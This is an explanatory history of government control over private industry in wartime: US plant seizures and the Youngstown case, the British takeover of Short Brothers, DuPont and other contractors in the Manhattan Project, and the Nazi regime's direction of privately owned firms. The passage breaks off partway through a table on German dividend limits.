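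To stop a strike, the government seized most American coal mines in 1943, including Pewee Coal's mine in Tennessee, which it held from May to October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government's lawyers argued before the Supreme Court that flags, notices and a few instructions to managers hadn't amounted to taking the property. Five of the nine justices disagreed, but they differed on how to calculate the compensation.

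Four of the five justices thought that the government took on a business's losses when it took over its operation. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth, would have paid only for losses caused by the government's own decisions. If a mine would have lost $30,000 under its owner and a government wage order added $2,000 to the loss, the four would have awarded the owner $32,000, and Reed $2,000. The award to Pewee was $2,241, for payments to miners that the War Labor Board had ordered. Both views supported that sum, so the Court did not have to choose between them.

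### The limit set in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He told the steel companies' presidents to run the mills for the government, much as Roosevelt would have done. But the Smith-Connally Act had expired. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a president ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days, but not seize the plants. The Defense Production Act of 1950 didn't give Truman the power he needed either.

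When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers relied on his constitutional powers and copied much of their argument from the Montgomery Ward briefs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that only Congress could authorize such a seizure, even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without its approval. Robert Jackson and Tom Clark voted with the majority, although both had taken a broader view of presidential power as attorneys general.

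The decision protects owners from a president who acts alone, but not from Congress, which could pass another law like the Smith-Connally Act. The wartime seizures under that act had a firmer legal basis than Truman's, although the Montgomery Ward case shows how much room there was to argue about which businesses the act covered.

### A harsher method in Britain

Short Brothers built Stirling bombers and Sunderland flying boats for the Royal Air Force. The British government was unhappy with its management, and in March 1943 it used wartime regulations to buy all the company's shares, whether or not the holders wanted to sell. Oswald Short, the last of the founding brothers in the business, lost his position. The shareholders later argued that they deserved part of the value of the whole company. The courts held that they were entitled only to the market value of their individual shares,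 which excluded any premium a buyer might pay for control.

Dodge and Avery expected to get their companies back and did. Short Brothers' shareholders received money but lost their claim to the company's future profits. They were still much better off than the owners whom the Nazi regime expropriated.

### How much did the threat matter?

We can't tell how many employers accepted a War Labor Board ruling because they feared seizure. Most disputes that reached the board ended on terms it had set, and Avery's retreat in 1942 suggests that a direct order from the president could influence an owner. But many employers also wanted to avoid a strike, keep their government contracts or look patriotic. The threat of seizure probably made more difference to an owner who had already decided to fight a union than to one who was willing to accept it.

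Seizure was also less frightening to an employer who hadn't caused the dispute. A company whose workers were on strike might get them back while keeping its managers and profits. At the Federal shipyards in New Jersey, the company's officers stayed on hand throughout the Navy's stay in 1941 and gave it what the Navy called "damned good advice", according to TIME. Army officials found that managers often saw a seizure as a chance to get rid of strike leaders, while union leaders hoped to use one against unfriendly supervisors.

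The government depended on managers even when it sent soldiers to seize a plant. Willcox and Landis point out that a plant would have to close if a large part of its management refused to take orders. The Army found a company to run S. A. Woods, which had about 1,000 workers, but it never used that method again. Replacing the management of General Motors or U.S. Steel would have been far harder. Seizure was therefore more useful against a single stubborn employer than against the companies the war effort relied on most.

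Seizures also fed a conflict between business and government over labor policy, according to Jaworski's review of Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation*. Unions grew during the war, but a backlash later helped produce election defeats and laws that weakened them. Employers who lost individual disputes with the War Labor Board thus got some of what they wanted from Congress in 1947.

There is much less evidence that the threat of seizure made companies accept weapons contracts. Henry Ford refused one before the government had much power to force him, and later the government could usually offer companies a plant, a tax break or scarce materials. Alcoa and Bethlehem Steel bargained for better terms, and the government did not send soldiers to their offices. Soldiers did carry Avery out of his office, but that dispute was over his refusal to sign a contract with warehouse workers.

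## How did the Manhattan Project use private companies?

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, spent most of its money on factories that private companies built and ran. The Army owned the factories but had nobody who could run them. They made the enriched uranium and plutonium needed for bombs at Los Alamos, which was in a different state and was where scientists designed the bomb. People who think of the project as a government laboratory, including some who want an AI project on the same lines, usually have Los Alamos in mind.

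### The plants and their contractors

About seven in a thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so the project separated them by their slight difference in weight. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Y-12 plant sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. The nearby K-25 plant pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often. According to the Department of Energy, K-25 supplied partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for final enrichment.

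Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Its reactors turned a little of their uranium-238 into plutonium, and chemical plants then extracted it.

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September 1942 of the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army office that ran the project. These were its main sites:

| Site | Main designer and builder | Operator | Cost to the end of 1945 |
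|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | DuPont | DuPont | $390 million |
| Y-12 | Stone and Webster | Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak | $478 million |
| K-25 | Kellex (design) and J. A. Jones (construction) | A subsidiary of Union Carbide | $512 million |
| Los Alamos | The Army and its building contractors | University of California | $74 million |

Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission puts total spending by then at about $1.9 billion. By its figures, Oak Ridge and Hanford, with their towns and power supplies, took 84 percent, Los Alamos took 4 percent, and research elsewhere took about another 4 percent. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending by Groves and his staff at $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but that figure probably includes spending in 1946.

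Jobs followed a similar pattern, with construction workers making up some two-thirds of the about 129,000 people the project employed in June 1944. The Manhattan District (1947), in its own history of Y-12, estimates that recruiters interviewed 400,000 people for Stone and Webster's work.

Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had invented the Y-12 process, but it had only a supporting role once construction started. Atomic Archive recounts that at a meeting in December 1942, Stone and Webster took over design and construction, while Lawrence agreed to supply experimental data. Groves then recruited Tennessee Eastman to run the plant and arranged for Westinghouse and others to make the equipment. When the first set of magnets was ready in November 1943, dirt in the oil lines caused electrical faults, and the coils had to go back to the manufacturer for rewinding. Fixing problems like this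 took a factory and people who knew how to wind coils, which a physics department didn't have.

Scientists at Columbia University began the research for K-25. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg joined them early in 1942 and later set up a separate company, Kellex, to design the plant. In March 1945 a subsidiary of Union Carbide took over the Columbia laboratory, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation of the Uranium Isotopes by Gaseous Diffusion*.

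### How Groves persuaded DuPont

In October 1942, some scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which was developing the reactors, told Groves they could design and build the plutonium plant without a big company if they had 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. In the memoir extracts that Isegoria reproduces, Groves calls this absurd because the construction force at Hanford eventually reached 45,000. He was writing with hindsight, but nobody at the laboratory had ever run a project even a tenth that size.

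Groves wanted DuPont, a Delaware chemical company that had made explosives since 1802. Unlike most chemical companies, which hired outside firms to build their plants, DuPont designed and built its own. In the First World War it had built a smokeless powder plant near Nashville and a town for 30,000 workers. The Army also knew the company well from its wartime explosives plants.

DuPont joined the project in stages, at first without knowing what it was. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to Chicago for work that the Army described only as of great military importance, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943). On 3 October it agreed to design and build the plant that would separate plutonium from used uranium. Groves then asked it to take on the reactors too.

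On 31 October he told DuPont officials that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, they hesitated because a nuclear chain reaction was far outside their experience and the project would take technical staff they were already short of. They sent some of their best engineers to Chicago for a week, and on 10 November told Groves that regular production might begin in 1945 if every favorable assumption held, but that the odds were poor.

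DuPont's executives were also afraid of an accident, because nobody was quite sure that a reactor wouldn't devastate the area around it. "The losses conceivable in connection with this thing were just appalling", the company's president, Walter Carpenter, recalled in an interview quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Groves replied that President Roosevelt and his advisers thought the project was of the utmost importance. Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont executive who became the link with Chicago, said afterwards that this made the work a patriotic duty. Groves sent DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December, the day before the first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago. DuPont therefore committed to building full-scale reactors before anyone had shown that a reactor would work.

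DuPont's directors had to approve the contract. In his memoir, Groves describes how Carpenter laid papers about the project face down on the boardroom table, told the directors they could read them but that he would prefer they didn't, and asked for their consent. Nobody turned a paper over. DuPont's managers thus took on one of the largest industrial jobs of the war without the shareholders or most of the directors knowing what it was.

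The government had the legal power to place compulsory orders, but Groves relied on persuasion. An order could have forced DuPont to accept a contract but not to send its best engineers, whom Groves needed more than the contract.

### A fee of one dollar

DuPont was still recovering from the reputation it had acquired in the First World War, when it made 40 percent of the smokeless powder the Allies used. In 1934 a Senate committee questioned members of the du Pont family about their profits, and a best-selling book called arms makers "merchants of death". Carpenter didn't want to go through that again over a weapon more terrible than any before it. The company set these terms:

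- The government would pay all costs, including the salaries of DuPont's staff.
- DuPont would take no profit. Its fee was one dollar, and it would return anything left over from its allowances.
- All patents from the work would belong to the government.
- The government would cover any losses or liabilities.
- DuPont would have complete control of the design, construction and operation of the plant.
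- It would leave the atomic weapons business after the war.

The dollar was a formality. Lawyers wanted some fee in the contract, Groves explains in the extracts in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. He adds in the memoir that DuPont received the dollar and that government auditors then asked for 33 cents back, because the contract had ended early. But Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid. (Both could be true if the auditors argued about it for long enough.)

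A 2 percent fee on the $390 million spent at Hanford would have earned DuPont $7.8 million. If the company was in the top bracket of the excess profits tax, it would have kept little more than $1 million of that, even counting the refund promised after the war. DuPont therefore gave up little to avoid another round of hearings. The indemnity could have been worth far more, since an accident on the scale Carpenter feared might have ruined the company. DuPont asked for evidence that Roosevelt himself accepted this risk, so Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's scientific research office, described the arrangement in a letter. Roosevelt initialed it, and DuPont kept a photostat.

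DuPont had refused a profit, but the Justice Department still sued it in January 1944, while it was building Hanford. The suit accused DuPont and its British partner, Imperial Chemical Industries, of dividing up world markets.

### Engineers and scientists

DuPont isolated the plutonium work in a separate division of its Explosives Department. The Metallurgical Laboratory became a supplier of research and advice, though its scientists continued to check DuPont's drawings. Many of them resented this arrangement. They thought the company was slow and overcautious, and that a group of clever physicists could have had a reactor running sooner.

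The number of tubes in the reactor became the best-known test of these complaints. Each reactor was a huge block of graphite with horizontal tubes that held the uranium. Eugene Wigner's group at Chicago calculated that about 1,500 tubes, in a roughly circular pattern, would be enough. DuPont's engineers filled in the corners, bringing the total to 2,004. The extra 504 tubes took time and money, and were unnecessary according to the physics known at the time.

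The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944. It ran for some hours, then lost power and shut itself down. Several hours later it came back to life, and then the same thing happened again. The physicists worked out the cause within days:

1. Splitting uranium atoms produces radioactive iodine, which decays into a gas, xenon-135.
2. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, and the chain reaction needs those neutrons to continue.
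3. As the xenon builds up, the reaction slows and stops.
4. Half of the remaining xenon decays about every nine hours, so after a while the reaction can start again.

More uranium would supply enough neutrons to make up for the loss. DuPont loaded the spare tubes, and the reactor reached full power in early 1945. If the reactor had had only 1,500 tubes, DuPont might have had to rebuild it. Two more reactors of the same design were under construction.

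This is good evidence for giving engineers the final say over a plant, but it's easy to overstate. DuPont added a margin because chemical plants had often surprised it, not because it foresaw xenon, although John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with the company, had warned that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons. The scientists also won some of the arguments. DuPont first planned to cool the reactors with helium but switched to water in early 1943, as Wigner had urged. Without the physicists, the company would have had a reactor that didn't work and no idea why. The Department of Energy notes that relations between the two groups improved.

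### What the other contractors got

DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual. Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12 for a fixed fee of $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven "racetracks" (the oval rings of magnets and tanks that separated the uranium) and $4,000 for each additional one. With seven racetracks running, the fee came to $75,000 a month. Union Carbide's subsidiary also received $75,000 a month for K-25. At this rate an operator earned $900,000 a year before tax. That was a generous return on capital, since the operator didn't invest in the plant, but very little compared with the hundreds of millions the plant cost.

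Stone and Webster's construction work at Y-12 grew because Groves more than doubled the size of the plant in September 1943 and the design kept changing. By July 1945 construction had cost about $304 million under three successive contracts.

Patents mattered more to some companies than fees. Vacuum pumps, instruments and corrosion-resistant metals had peacetime uses, and a firm that controlled the patents could profit from them for years. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered the government to control the project through patents as far as possible. The Manhattan District (1946) describes how its lawyers turned this order into contract terms. The lawyers distinguished between the atomic field, which the government meant to control completely, and everything else. A company that brought more of its own knowledge to the work usually kept more rights outside the atomic field.

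Suppose an employee of a contractor invents a vacuum seal that is also useful in refrigerators. What the company gets depends on its contract:

| Type of contract | What the company keeps, at least |
|---|---|
| Supplying standard products | The invention, like any other it makes in the course of business |
| Production with some development | Sole rights to use and license it for refrigerators, apart from the government's own license |
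| Production with research | The right to use it in refrigerators, though others might also get it |
| Research | Nothing, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| DuPont's Hanford contract | Nothing |

In the middle two cases, the government controlled the use of the seal in atomic work. It also controlled any rights that a research contractor didn't receive.

In three early contracts, General Electric insisted on keeping title to any invention that neither controlled the project nor was important to it. It later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts, but the lawyers still used its version for some production work. Several of the Army's local engineers then copied that version into other companies' contracts, thinking it had become standard, and the District had to renegotiate them.

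DuPont had the opposite concern and didn't want to be responsible for reporting its employees' inventions. It also wanted a representative of the University of Chicago to certify, before its employees signed a patent application, that the idea had come from them and not from somebody at the university. Presumably it didn't want to be accused of taking credit for the scientists' work. DuPont did care about patents, since it accepted the normal terms in its other contracts with the District, but it wanted to own nothing connected with Hanford.

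By the end of 1946 the lawyers had recorded about 5,600 inventions under 2,424 contracts and subcontracts, and had approved 2,100 of them for patent applications. They admitted in their history that they sometimes compromised on patents because the project needed results quickly. A company with skills that the Army couldn't get elsewhere was therefore in a good position to ask for an exception.

### What the Army kept

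The government owned these plants and everything they made. It owned many other war factories too, but the operators of these plants had no option to buy them.

The Army also supplied things that no company could have got for itself. On his third day in the job, Groves brought Donald Nelson at the War Production Board a letter to sign that would give the project the highest priority rating. Nelson refused, but signed after Groves said he would have to tell the president that the board wouldn't cooperate. Because copper was scarce, the Treasury lent about 14,700 tons of silver to use instead in the magnets at Y-12.

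Secrecy gave Groves another kind of control. He divided the work so that both workers and companies knew only what they needed for their own part. According to the history of Y-12, very few workers there understood the whole. A manufacturer might make thousands of pumps to an odd specification without learning what they would pump. It couldn't judge how badly the government needed them, so it was harder to demand a higher price, but it also couldn't suggest a better design. DuPont, which knew a good deal more, could bargain over the whole arrangement.

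Companies had some say in where plants were built. Groves decided that the plutonium plant should be far from any large city, and in December 1942 he sent an Army colonel and two DuPont engineers to find a site. They recommended Hanford, which had cold river water, plenty of electricity and few inhabitants. DuPont's advice mattered because its engineers knew what the reactors would need. Groves approved the site, and the government, which alone had the power to remove the residents, took the land.

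The companies had no comparable part in deciding what the plants were for. Roosevelt and his advisers decided to build a bomb, and Truman and his advisers decided how to use it. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, met executives from DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and Westinghouse to ask how long the Soviet Union would take to build similar plants. Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought that a copy of Hanford would take at least four or five years. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949. The committee also agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb against Japan, but it had invited the executives for their knowledge of factories.

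### Edgar Sengier's uranium

The government also depended on one private supplier for uranium ore. The Union Minière du Haut Katanga, a Belgian mining company, owned the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Its best ore was about 65 percent uranium oxide, while ore from Canada or Colorado usually contained around 1 percent or less. Edgar Sengier ran the company from New York during the war. Scientists had told him before it began that uranium might have military uses, and in late 1940 he had about 1,200 tons of rich ore shipped to a warehouse on Staten Island to keep it from the Germans.

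Sengier told the State Department more than once in 1942 about his company's uranium ore on Staten Island, and nobody seemed interested. On 18 September, Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan District came to his office. Sengier first asked whether Nichols had the authority to buy. Within an hour they had agreed on terms for the Staten Island ore, written on a sheet of yellow paper, and the Army also got a claim on about 3,000 tons above ground in the Congo. Roughly two-thirds of the project's wartime uranium came from Sengier's company.

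Sengier had a strong but limited bargaining position. The American government could find no other ore nearly as good, but the only other large buyer was Germany, and he wanted the Allies to win. His position improved when the Americans asked him to reopen the mine, which had closed before the war and flooded. They couldn't seize it because it was in an ally's territory. In 1944 the Belgian government in exile agreed to give the American and British governments first claim on the Congo's uranium for ten years. The British government also had some influence over the company because British investors held a large minority of its shares.

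In January 1944, by contrast, the Canadian government expropriated Eldorado, the company that mined and refined Canada's uranium, and compensated its shareholders. Eldorado's owners had also become essential to the project, but they were under the jurisdiction of a government that wanted to own the mine.

### A state monopoly run by contractors

In September 1945, weeks after Japan surrendered, DuPont asked Groves to find another company to replace it at Hanford. It agreed to stay until the end of October 1946. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, pleaded with Carpenter to continue, but Carpenter politely refused. General Electric took over in September 1946, also for a nominal fee. In return, the government agreed to build a nuclear research laboratory near the company's headquarters in Schenectady, New York. General Electric wanted reactor experience for its future power business, and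 that experience may have been worth more to it than a fee.

Congress had meanwhile decided who would own atomic energy in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 transferred the project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. It went much further than the Army's contracts:

- The commission became the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, whoever had made it.
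- It also became the only lawful owner of plants that could produce them in quantity. Small research reactors were an exception.
- Nobody could hold a patent on an invention useful only for making these materials or atomic weapons. The act revoked existing patents of this kind and promised the holders compensation.
- The commission controlled almost all information about weapons and reactors, even if a private person had discovered it.

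Companies could still mine uranium and make equipment, but the government had a monopoly on the rest of the atomic industry, more complete than anything it had attempted in steel or aluminum. This monopoly was easier to create because there was no private atomic industry to expropriate. The government already owned the plants and held most of the patents, and DuPont was eager to leave.

Contractors kept running the plants under the monopoly. The act let the commission hire them, and it did so almost everywhere. Union Carbide kept K-25 and took over Y-12 from Tennessee Eastman in 1947, while the University of California stayed at Los Alamos. In May 1950 the commission asked DuPont to come back and build reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, again wanted full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first years of operation.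 He also wanted a letter from Truman saying that national security required the work. DuPont got both, again charged a fee of one dollar, and stayed until April 1989. The commission owned every reactor at Savannah River, but it needed DuPont enough to accept the company's conditions.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first let private firms own and operate reactors, under a license from the commission, and it allowed more private patents. By then the government wanted nuclear power stations and wanted electricity companies to pay for at least part of them. The government kept title to the nuclear fuel until a further law in 1964.

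But ownership again exposed companies to the potential cost of an accident, and private insurers would cover only a small part of it. Manufacturers and electricity companies said they couldn't go ahead on that basis. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for each accident, which gave the owners of power stations part of the protection that DuPont had obtained for Hanford in 1942.

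## How did the Nazi state direct industry that stayed in private hands?

German officials directed private firms mainly by rationing their materials, controlling their prices, and offering contracts for factories that few firms would have built on their own. Managers kept much of their operating control. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms also kept "ample scope" to plan their own production and investment. Their actual scope depended on the year and on what they made.

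### Permits, prices and steel

The regime's first broad control was over imports. Germany was short of foreign currency, and under the New Plan of September 1934 importers needed official approval for currency before ordering abroad. Supervisory offices for cotton, metals and other materials decided who got it. A cotton mill could have customers, cash and idle looms and still be unable to buy cotton. The government also reorganized industry's associations that year. According to Bauerkämper, it divided industry into seven main groups and replaced elected representatives with appointed officials.

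Shortages pushed up prices, so in November 1936 the government froze most prices at their mid-October levels, though a price commissioner could allow exceptions. Buyers could no longer outbid each other for scarce steel, so in 1937 officials began to give quotas to the main users, including the armed forces and exporters, who passed them down to their suppliers. Officials promised more steel than the mills could deliver, as American officials later did with priority ratings.

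The Four Year Plan began in the same autumn as the price freeze. Foreign currency had become so short that the government was cutting food imports, and Hermann Göring was supposed to replace as many imports as possible with synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber and low-grade German ore. Bauerkämper describes the plan as a collection of measures rather than a coherent program. The plan greatly increased demand for steel, machines and building workers, which were already scarce.

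Hayes (2009), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, points out that by 1938 the state was rationing every factor of production, including labor. He calls the system "almost airtight" from 1942. That spring Central Planning, a small committee that Albert Speer dominated, took over dividing steel and other basic materials among the main users.

### What a textile mill could still decide

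Buchheim and Scherner take one of their examples from textiles, a consumer industry that depended on imported fibers. When a mill couldn't get enough cotton for its usual cloth, officials in Berlin left the owner to decide how to respond. The mill could sell more abroad, since officials wanted the foreign currency and would supply exporters with raw materials. It could also switch to synthetic fibers made in Germany, compete for orders for uniforms, or make less.

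But none of the choices was especially attractive. Hayes notes that exports often earned less than sales at home, because the Reichsmark was overvalued and the export subsidies were cumbersome. The government partly created the market for synthetic fibers by requiring clothing for German consumers to contain 20 percent artificial thread. It also made textile companies buy shares in five new regional fiber producers, so a mill owner might have to buy fiber from a company he had been forced to invest in.

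The war narrowed firms' choices further. Hayes cites studies of the harmonica maker Hohner and three office-machine manufacturers in Chemnitz. Between 1939 and 1942, these firms were able to keep making their usual products, in shrinking quantities, only by making more and more military goods.

Building a new plant was harder than changing what an existing one made. Early in 1939 the chemical company Degussa wanted new plants for metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two products in which it led the German market. Johannes Eckell, the official in charge of the chemical industry, refused it building permits and materials. He relented on one plant in March 1942 and on the other that September, too late for Degussa to finish either before the war ended. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben, which had once employed Eckell and whose projects he had favored. At the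 War Production Board, Donald Nelson had a rule against putting men in charge of their own industries, which was meant to prevent this kind of appointment.

Degussa also planned a large central factory to replace its scattered older ones. The government let it spend its own money on the project but gave no other help, because the factory wasn't vital to the war. The company made progress only after it changed the plans in 1942 to include more formaldehyde for military use. Even then, it had finished only one part of the site when the Soviet army arrived in March 1945.

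The textile example supports Buchheim and Scherner's argument about production better than their argument about investment. A mill could spin several kinds of fiber on its existing machines, but a company that wanted a new building needed steel, cement and workers, and by 1939 officials controlled all three. Buchheim and Scherner's argument about investment is stronger for projects the state wanted.

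### Who took the risk on a new factory?

A plant that made gasoline from coal could be profitable only while Germany kept out cheap imported oil, so its owner might have to close it if trade recovered. Göring's staff could have ordered companies to build such plants anyway, but Buchheim and Scherner find that officials generally respected freedom of contract, even in war-related projects, and offered firms a choice of several types of contract.

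| Contract | Who owned the plant | Who lost if the product stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed price and sales | The company | The state, for as long as the guarantee lasted |
| Subsidy, cheap loan or faster tax write-off | The company | Mostly the company, less whatever help it had received |
| Lease of a state-built plant | The state | The state |

Suppose a synthetic fuel plant costs 100 million Reichsmarks (RM) and will be worthless once imports resume. With a ten-year guarantee, the company sells fuel at a price that covers its costs and gradually pays for the plant. It gives up any profit above a ceiling, but it loses money only if imports are still cheap when the guarantee ends and it hasn't yet recovered what it spent. With a subsidy of RM 40 million and no guarantee, it could lose the other RM 60 million, but it keeps more of the gain if the plant turns out to be useful.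 A company that leases the plant from the state invests almost nothing and can't lose much, but it has no plant when the lease ends unless it can buy one.

Scherner has argued elsewhere that firms chose contracts according to what their managers expected. Managers who thought they could sell a product in peacetime wanted their firm to own the plant and would take on some of the risk, while those who saw no market apart from the armed forces preferred to let the state build it. This seems right as a general tendency, though Degussa's experience shows that managers could choose only among contracts for things officials wanted.

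The army used leases for most of its powder, explosives and ammunition plants. It owned a holding company, usually known as Montan, and a typical project worked like this:

1. The army's ordnance office decided that it needed an explosives plant and chose a private company with the right experience.
2. The company designed and built the plant at the army's expense.
3. Montan became the owner.
4. Montan leased the plant to a subsidiary that the company had set up to run it.
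5. The subsidiary sold its output to the army and paid rent to Montan.

The Defense Plant Corporation did something similar in the United States a few years later. Using a subsidiary also partly separated the parent company's books and name from a business that might go bankrupt or look bad after the war.

Buchheim and Scherner's best example of bargaining is Froriep, a company that made machines for armaments plants and for the industries the Four Year Plan was promoting. In the late 1930s home demand was so strong that it threatened to crowd out Froriep's exports, and its managers considered enlarging the factory. They worried about having too much capacity when the arms boom ended, so they asked for a subsidized loan and for permission to write off the new plant unusually fast, which would lower the company's taxes. Officials refused the write-off, so Froriep refused to invest, and the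 officials eventually accepted its terms.

Congress gave American companies similar tax relief in October 1940 for much the same reason. Froriep's success shows that officials in a dictatorship could lose a negotiation with a medium-sized private company. But Froriep made machines that other arms manufacturers were waiting for. Officials would have had little reason to give the same terms to a maker of consumer goods such as harmonicas.

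### Why the regime kept private owners

Buchheim and Scherner list several motives for leaving industry in private hands, including the regime's belief that private property encouraged people to work efficiently. A manager who expects his company to keep part of what it saves will look for savings that an official would miss. The state also needed the companies' expertise, as it had needed IG Farben's chemists in 1933.

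Hitler's own views pointed the same way. Bel, in *Against the mainstream*, writes that Hitler was an enemy of free markets but, as a social Darwinist, was reluctant to do away with property and competition altogether. In Bel's summary, owners were fairly free inside their firms and tightly restricted in the market. Ownership was also conditional, because the regime expected entrepreneurs to serve the "people's community". (Bel supports this partly with remarks reported by Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi politician whose account most historians now distrust.)

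The regime had no principled objection to state ownership. It nationalized the aircraft companies Arado and Junkers, and the state-owned Reichswerke Hermann Göring became one of the largest industrial groups in Europe. Officials usually left companies in private hands because private ownership was useful, but they made exceptions when they thought the owners weren't producing what the state needed.

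### The sale of state shares

The regime also sold companies and shares that the state owned, many of them acquired during the Depression. Other Western governments were not doing so systematically at the time. Bel finds sales worth at least RM 595.5 million between April 1934 and March 1938.

| Holding | Approximate date | RM million |
|---|---|---|
| Railway preference shares | 1934–35 budget | 224 |
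| Dresdner Bank | 1936–37 | 141 |
| United Steelworks | 1936 | 100 |
| Commerzbank | 1936–37 | 57 |
| Deutsche Bank | 1935–37 | 50 |
| Smaller holdings in steel, shipbuilding and shipping | 1936–37 | 24 |

Banks and railways account for almost four-fifths of the total. The railway figure comes from a budget that planned the sale, and the government kept the ordinary shares. Steel, mining and shipbuilding brought in about RM 110 million, mostly from one block of shares in United Steelworks. A reorganization had already cut the state's holding in that company from 52 percent to under 25 percent, too little to give it any special rights.

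Bel rejects ideology as the main reason for these sales, since the Nazi program had called for nationalizing trusts and banks. He thinks the government wanted money and the support of businessmen. Fritz Thyssen, who gained the leading position in United Steelworks, had been one of only two big industrialists to back the Nazis before they became the strongest party.

The financial motive looks weaker when the sales are compared with the deficit. Bel calls the proceeds an important source of revenue, and at 1.37 percent of tax revenue they were similar in scale to those of European privatizations in the late 1990s. But by the figures he reprints, the government spent about RM 11 billion more than it collected in taxes from April 1934 to March 1936. Sales in those two years raised RM 243 million, or 2.2 percent of the gap, though officials short of money would still have welcomed it.

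These sales transferred ownership but left control of policy with the state. Bel stresses that state control of the economy was growing at the same time, so his paper doesn't support people who cite the sales as proof that the Nazis believed in free markets. A 1934 banking law had given officials close supervision of the banks before the state sold most of its shares in them. In 1937 *The Banker*, a British magazine, commented that control over the banks was now "complete and final", so the government no longer needed the shares.

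Bel also counts as privatization the welfare and workplace services that the government handed to Nazi Party organizations, though that stretches the term. The German Labor Front, for instance, took over some factory inspections and was funded by fees that workers in practice had to pay.

### Todt, Speer and the committees

Fritz Todt, an engineer who had directed the building of the autobahns, became minister for armaments and munitions in 1940. He thought that military officers interfered too much in factories and that manufacturers should organize production themselves. He set up committees of industrialists and engineers for tanks, ammunition and other weapons. After Todt died in a plane crash in February 1942, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, succeeded him and extended the system with "rings" for parts and materials used in many weapons, such as ball bearings and forgings.

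Todt and Speer called this system the self-administration of industry, but it gave industrialists more control over methods than aims. Hitler, the armed forces and the ministry decided how many tanks they wanted. The tank committee, headed by the steel executive Walter Rohland, then decided which factories would build them, moved orders from slow plants to efficient ones, and made companies share methods and reduce the number of models. A manager on leave from one company could thus tell a competitor what to make, a power that the War Production Board's advisory committees in Washington lacked.

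Industrialists as a group gained authority over production that officers had previously exercised, but an individual owner could lose his orders if the committee judged his factory inefficient. He then had little chance of finding other work without a steel allocation. Large firms supplied most of the committee's members, so they probably had less to fear than small ones.

The ministry also changed how it paid for weapons. Under the rules of 1938, the price of a public order usually depended on the manufacturer's costs, so firms had as little reason to save money as American firms had under the old percentage contracts. In 1942 the ministry moved many orders to fixed prices, so a manufacturer could keep what it saved, at least until the next price review. Where costs varied widely between firms, officials set several price levels, and a firm that accepted the lowest price could keep more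 of what it saved.

The arms production index published by Speer's ministry more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, despite heavy bombing. This seemed to prove that the system worked. Later writers called it the "armaments miracle" and, like Speer himself, gave him most of the credit.

Economic historians have found problems with this story. The index's base months, January and February 1942, were poor ones for production. Factories that companies had started building in 1939–41 were coming into use, and the armaments industry was getting more workers and materials, many of them taken from occupied countries. Lutz Budraß, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb examined annual audits of aircraft manufacturers and found that the Air Ministry had introduced fixed prices in 1937 and concentrated production on fewer models from 1938. Productivity then rose fairly steadily as workers learned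 to build the same aircraft faster. The audits showed no sudden change when Speer took office.

Aircraft are a good test of the general claim, because they made up a large part of German arms production and Speer didn't control them until 1944. The industry grew quickly without him. The audits provide less evidence on tanks and ammunition, which his committees ran, and the committees may have done better there than the old system would have. But Speer's results can't show what industrial self-administration achieves by itself, because he also had much more labor and materials to work with.

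### Profits that owners couldn't freely use

German industry became very profitable in the 1930s as sales recovered from the Depression, the state bought weapons, and the regime destroyed the unions and held down wages. Mark Spoerer reconstructed the profits of industrial corporations from tax records and found much higher returns on equity in the later 1930s than in the 1920s.

The state took a growing share of corporate profits. Hayes reports that the tax rate rose by five percentage points a year, from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942. By Bel's figures, revenue from the tax grew almost fifteenfold between 1932–33 and 1937–38, but 1932–33 was the bottom of the Depression, when many companies had little profit to tax. From 1941 price officials could also take back profits they considered excessive, which resembled renegotiation in the United States.

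A law of December 1934 limited dividends. A company could generally pay shareholders up to 6 percent of its capital in cash, or 8 percent in some cases, and had to put anything above that into government bonds on their behalf. Suppose a company has RM 100 million of capital and earns RM 20 million before tax:

| | 1938, tax at 35 percent | 1942, tax at 55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | RM 7 million | RM 11 million |
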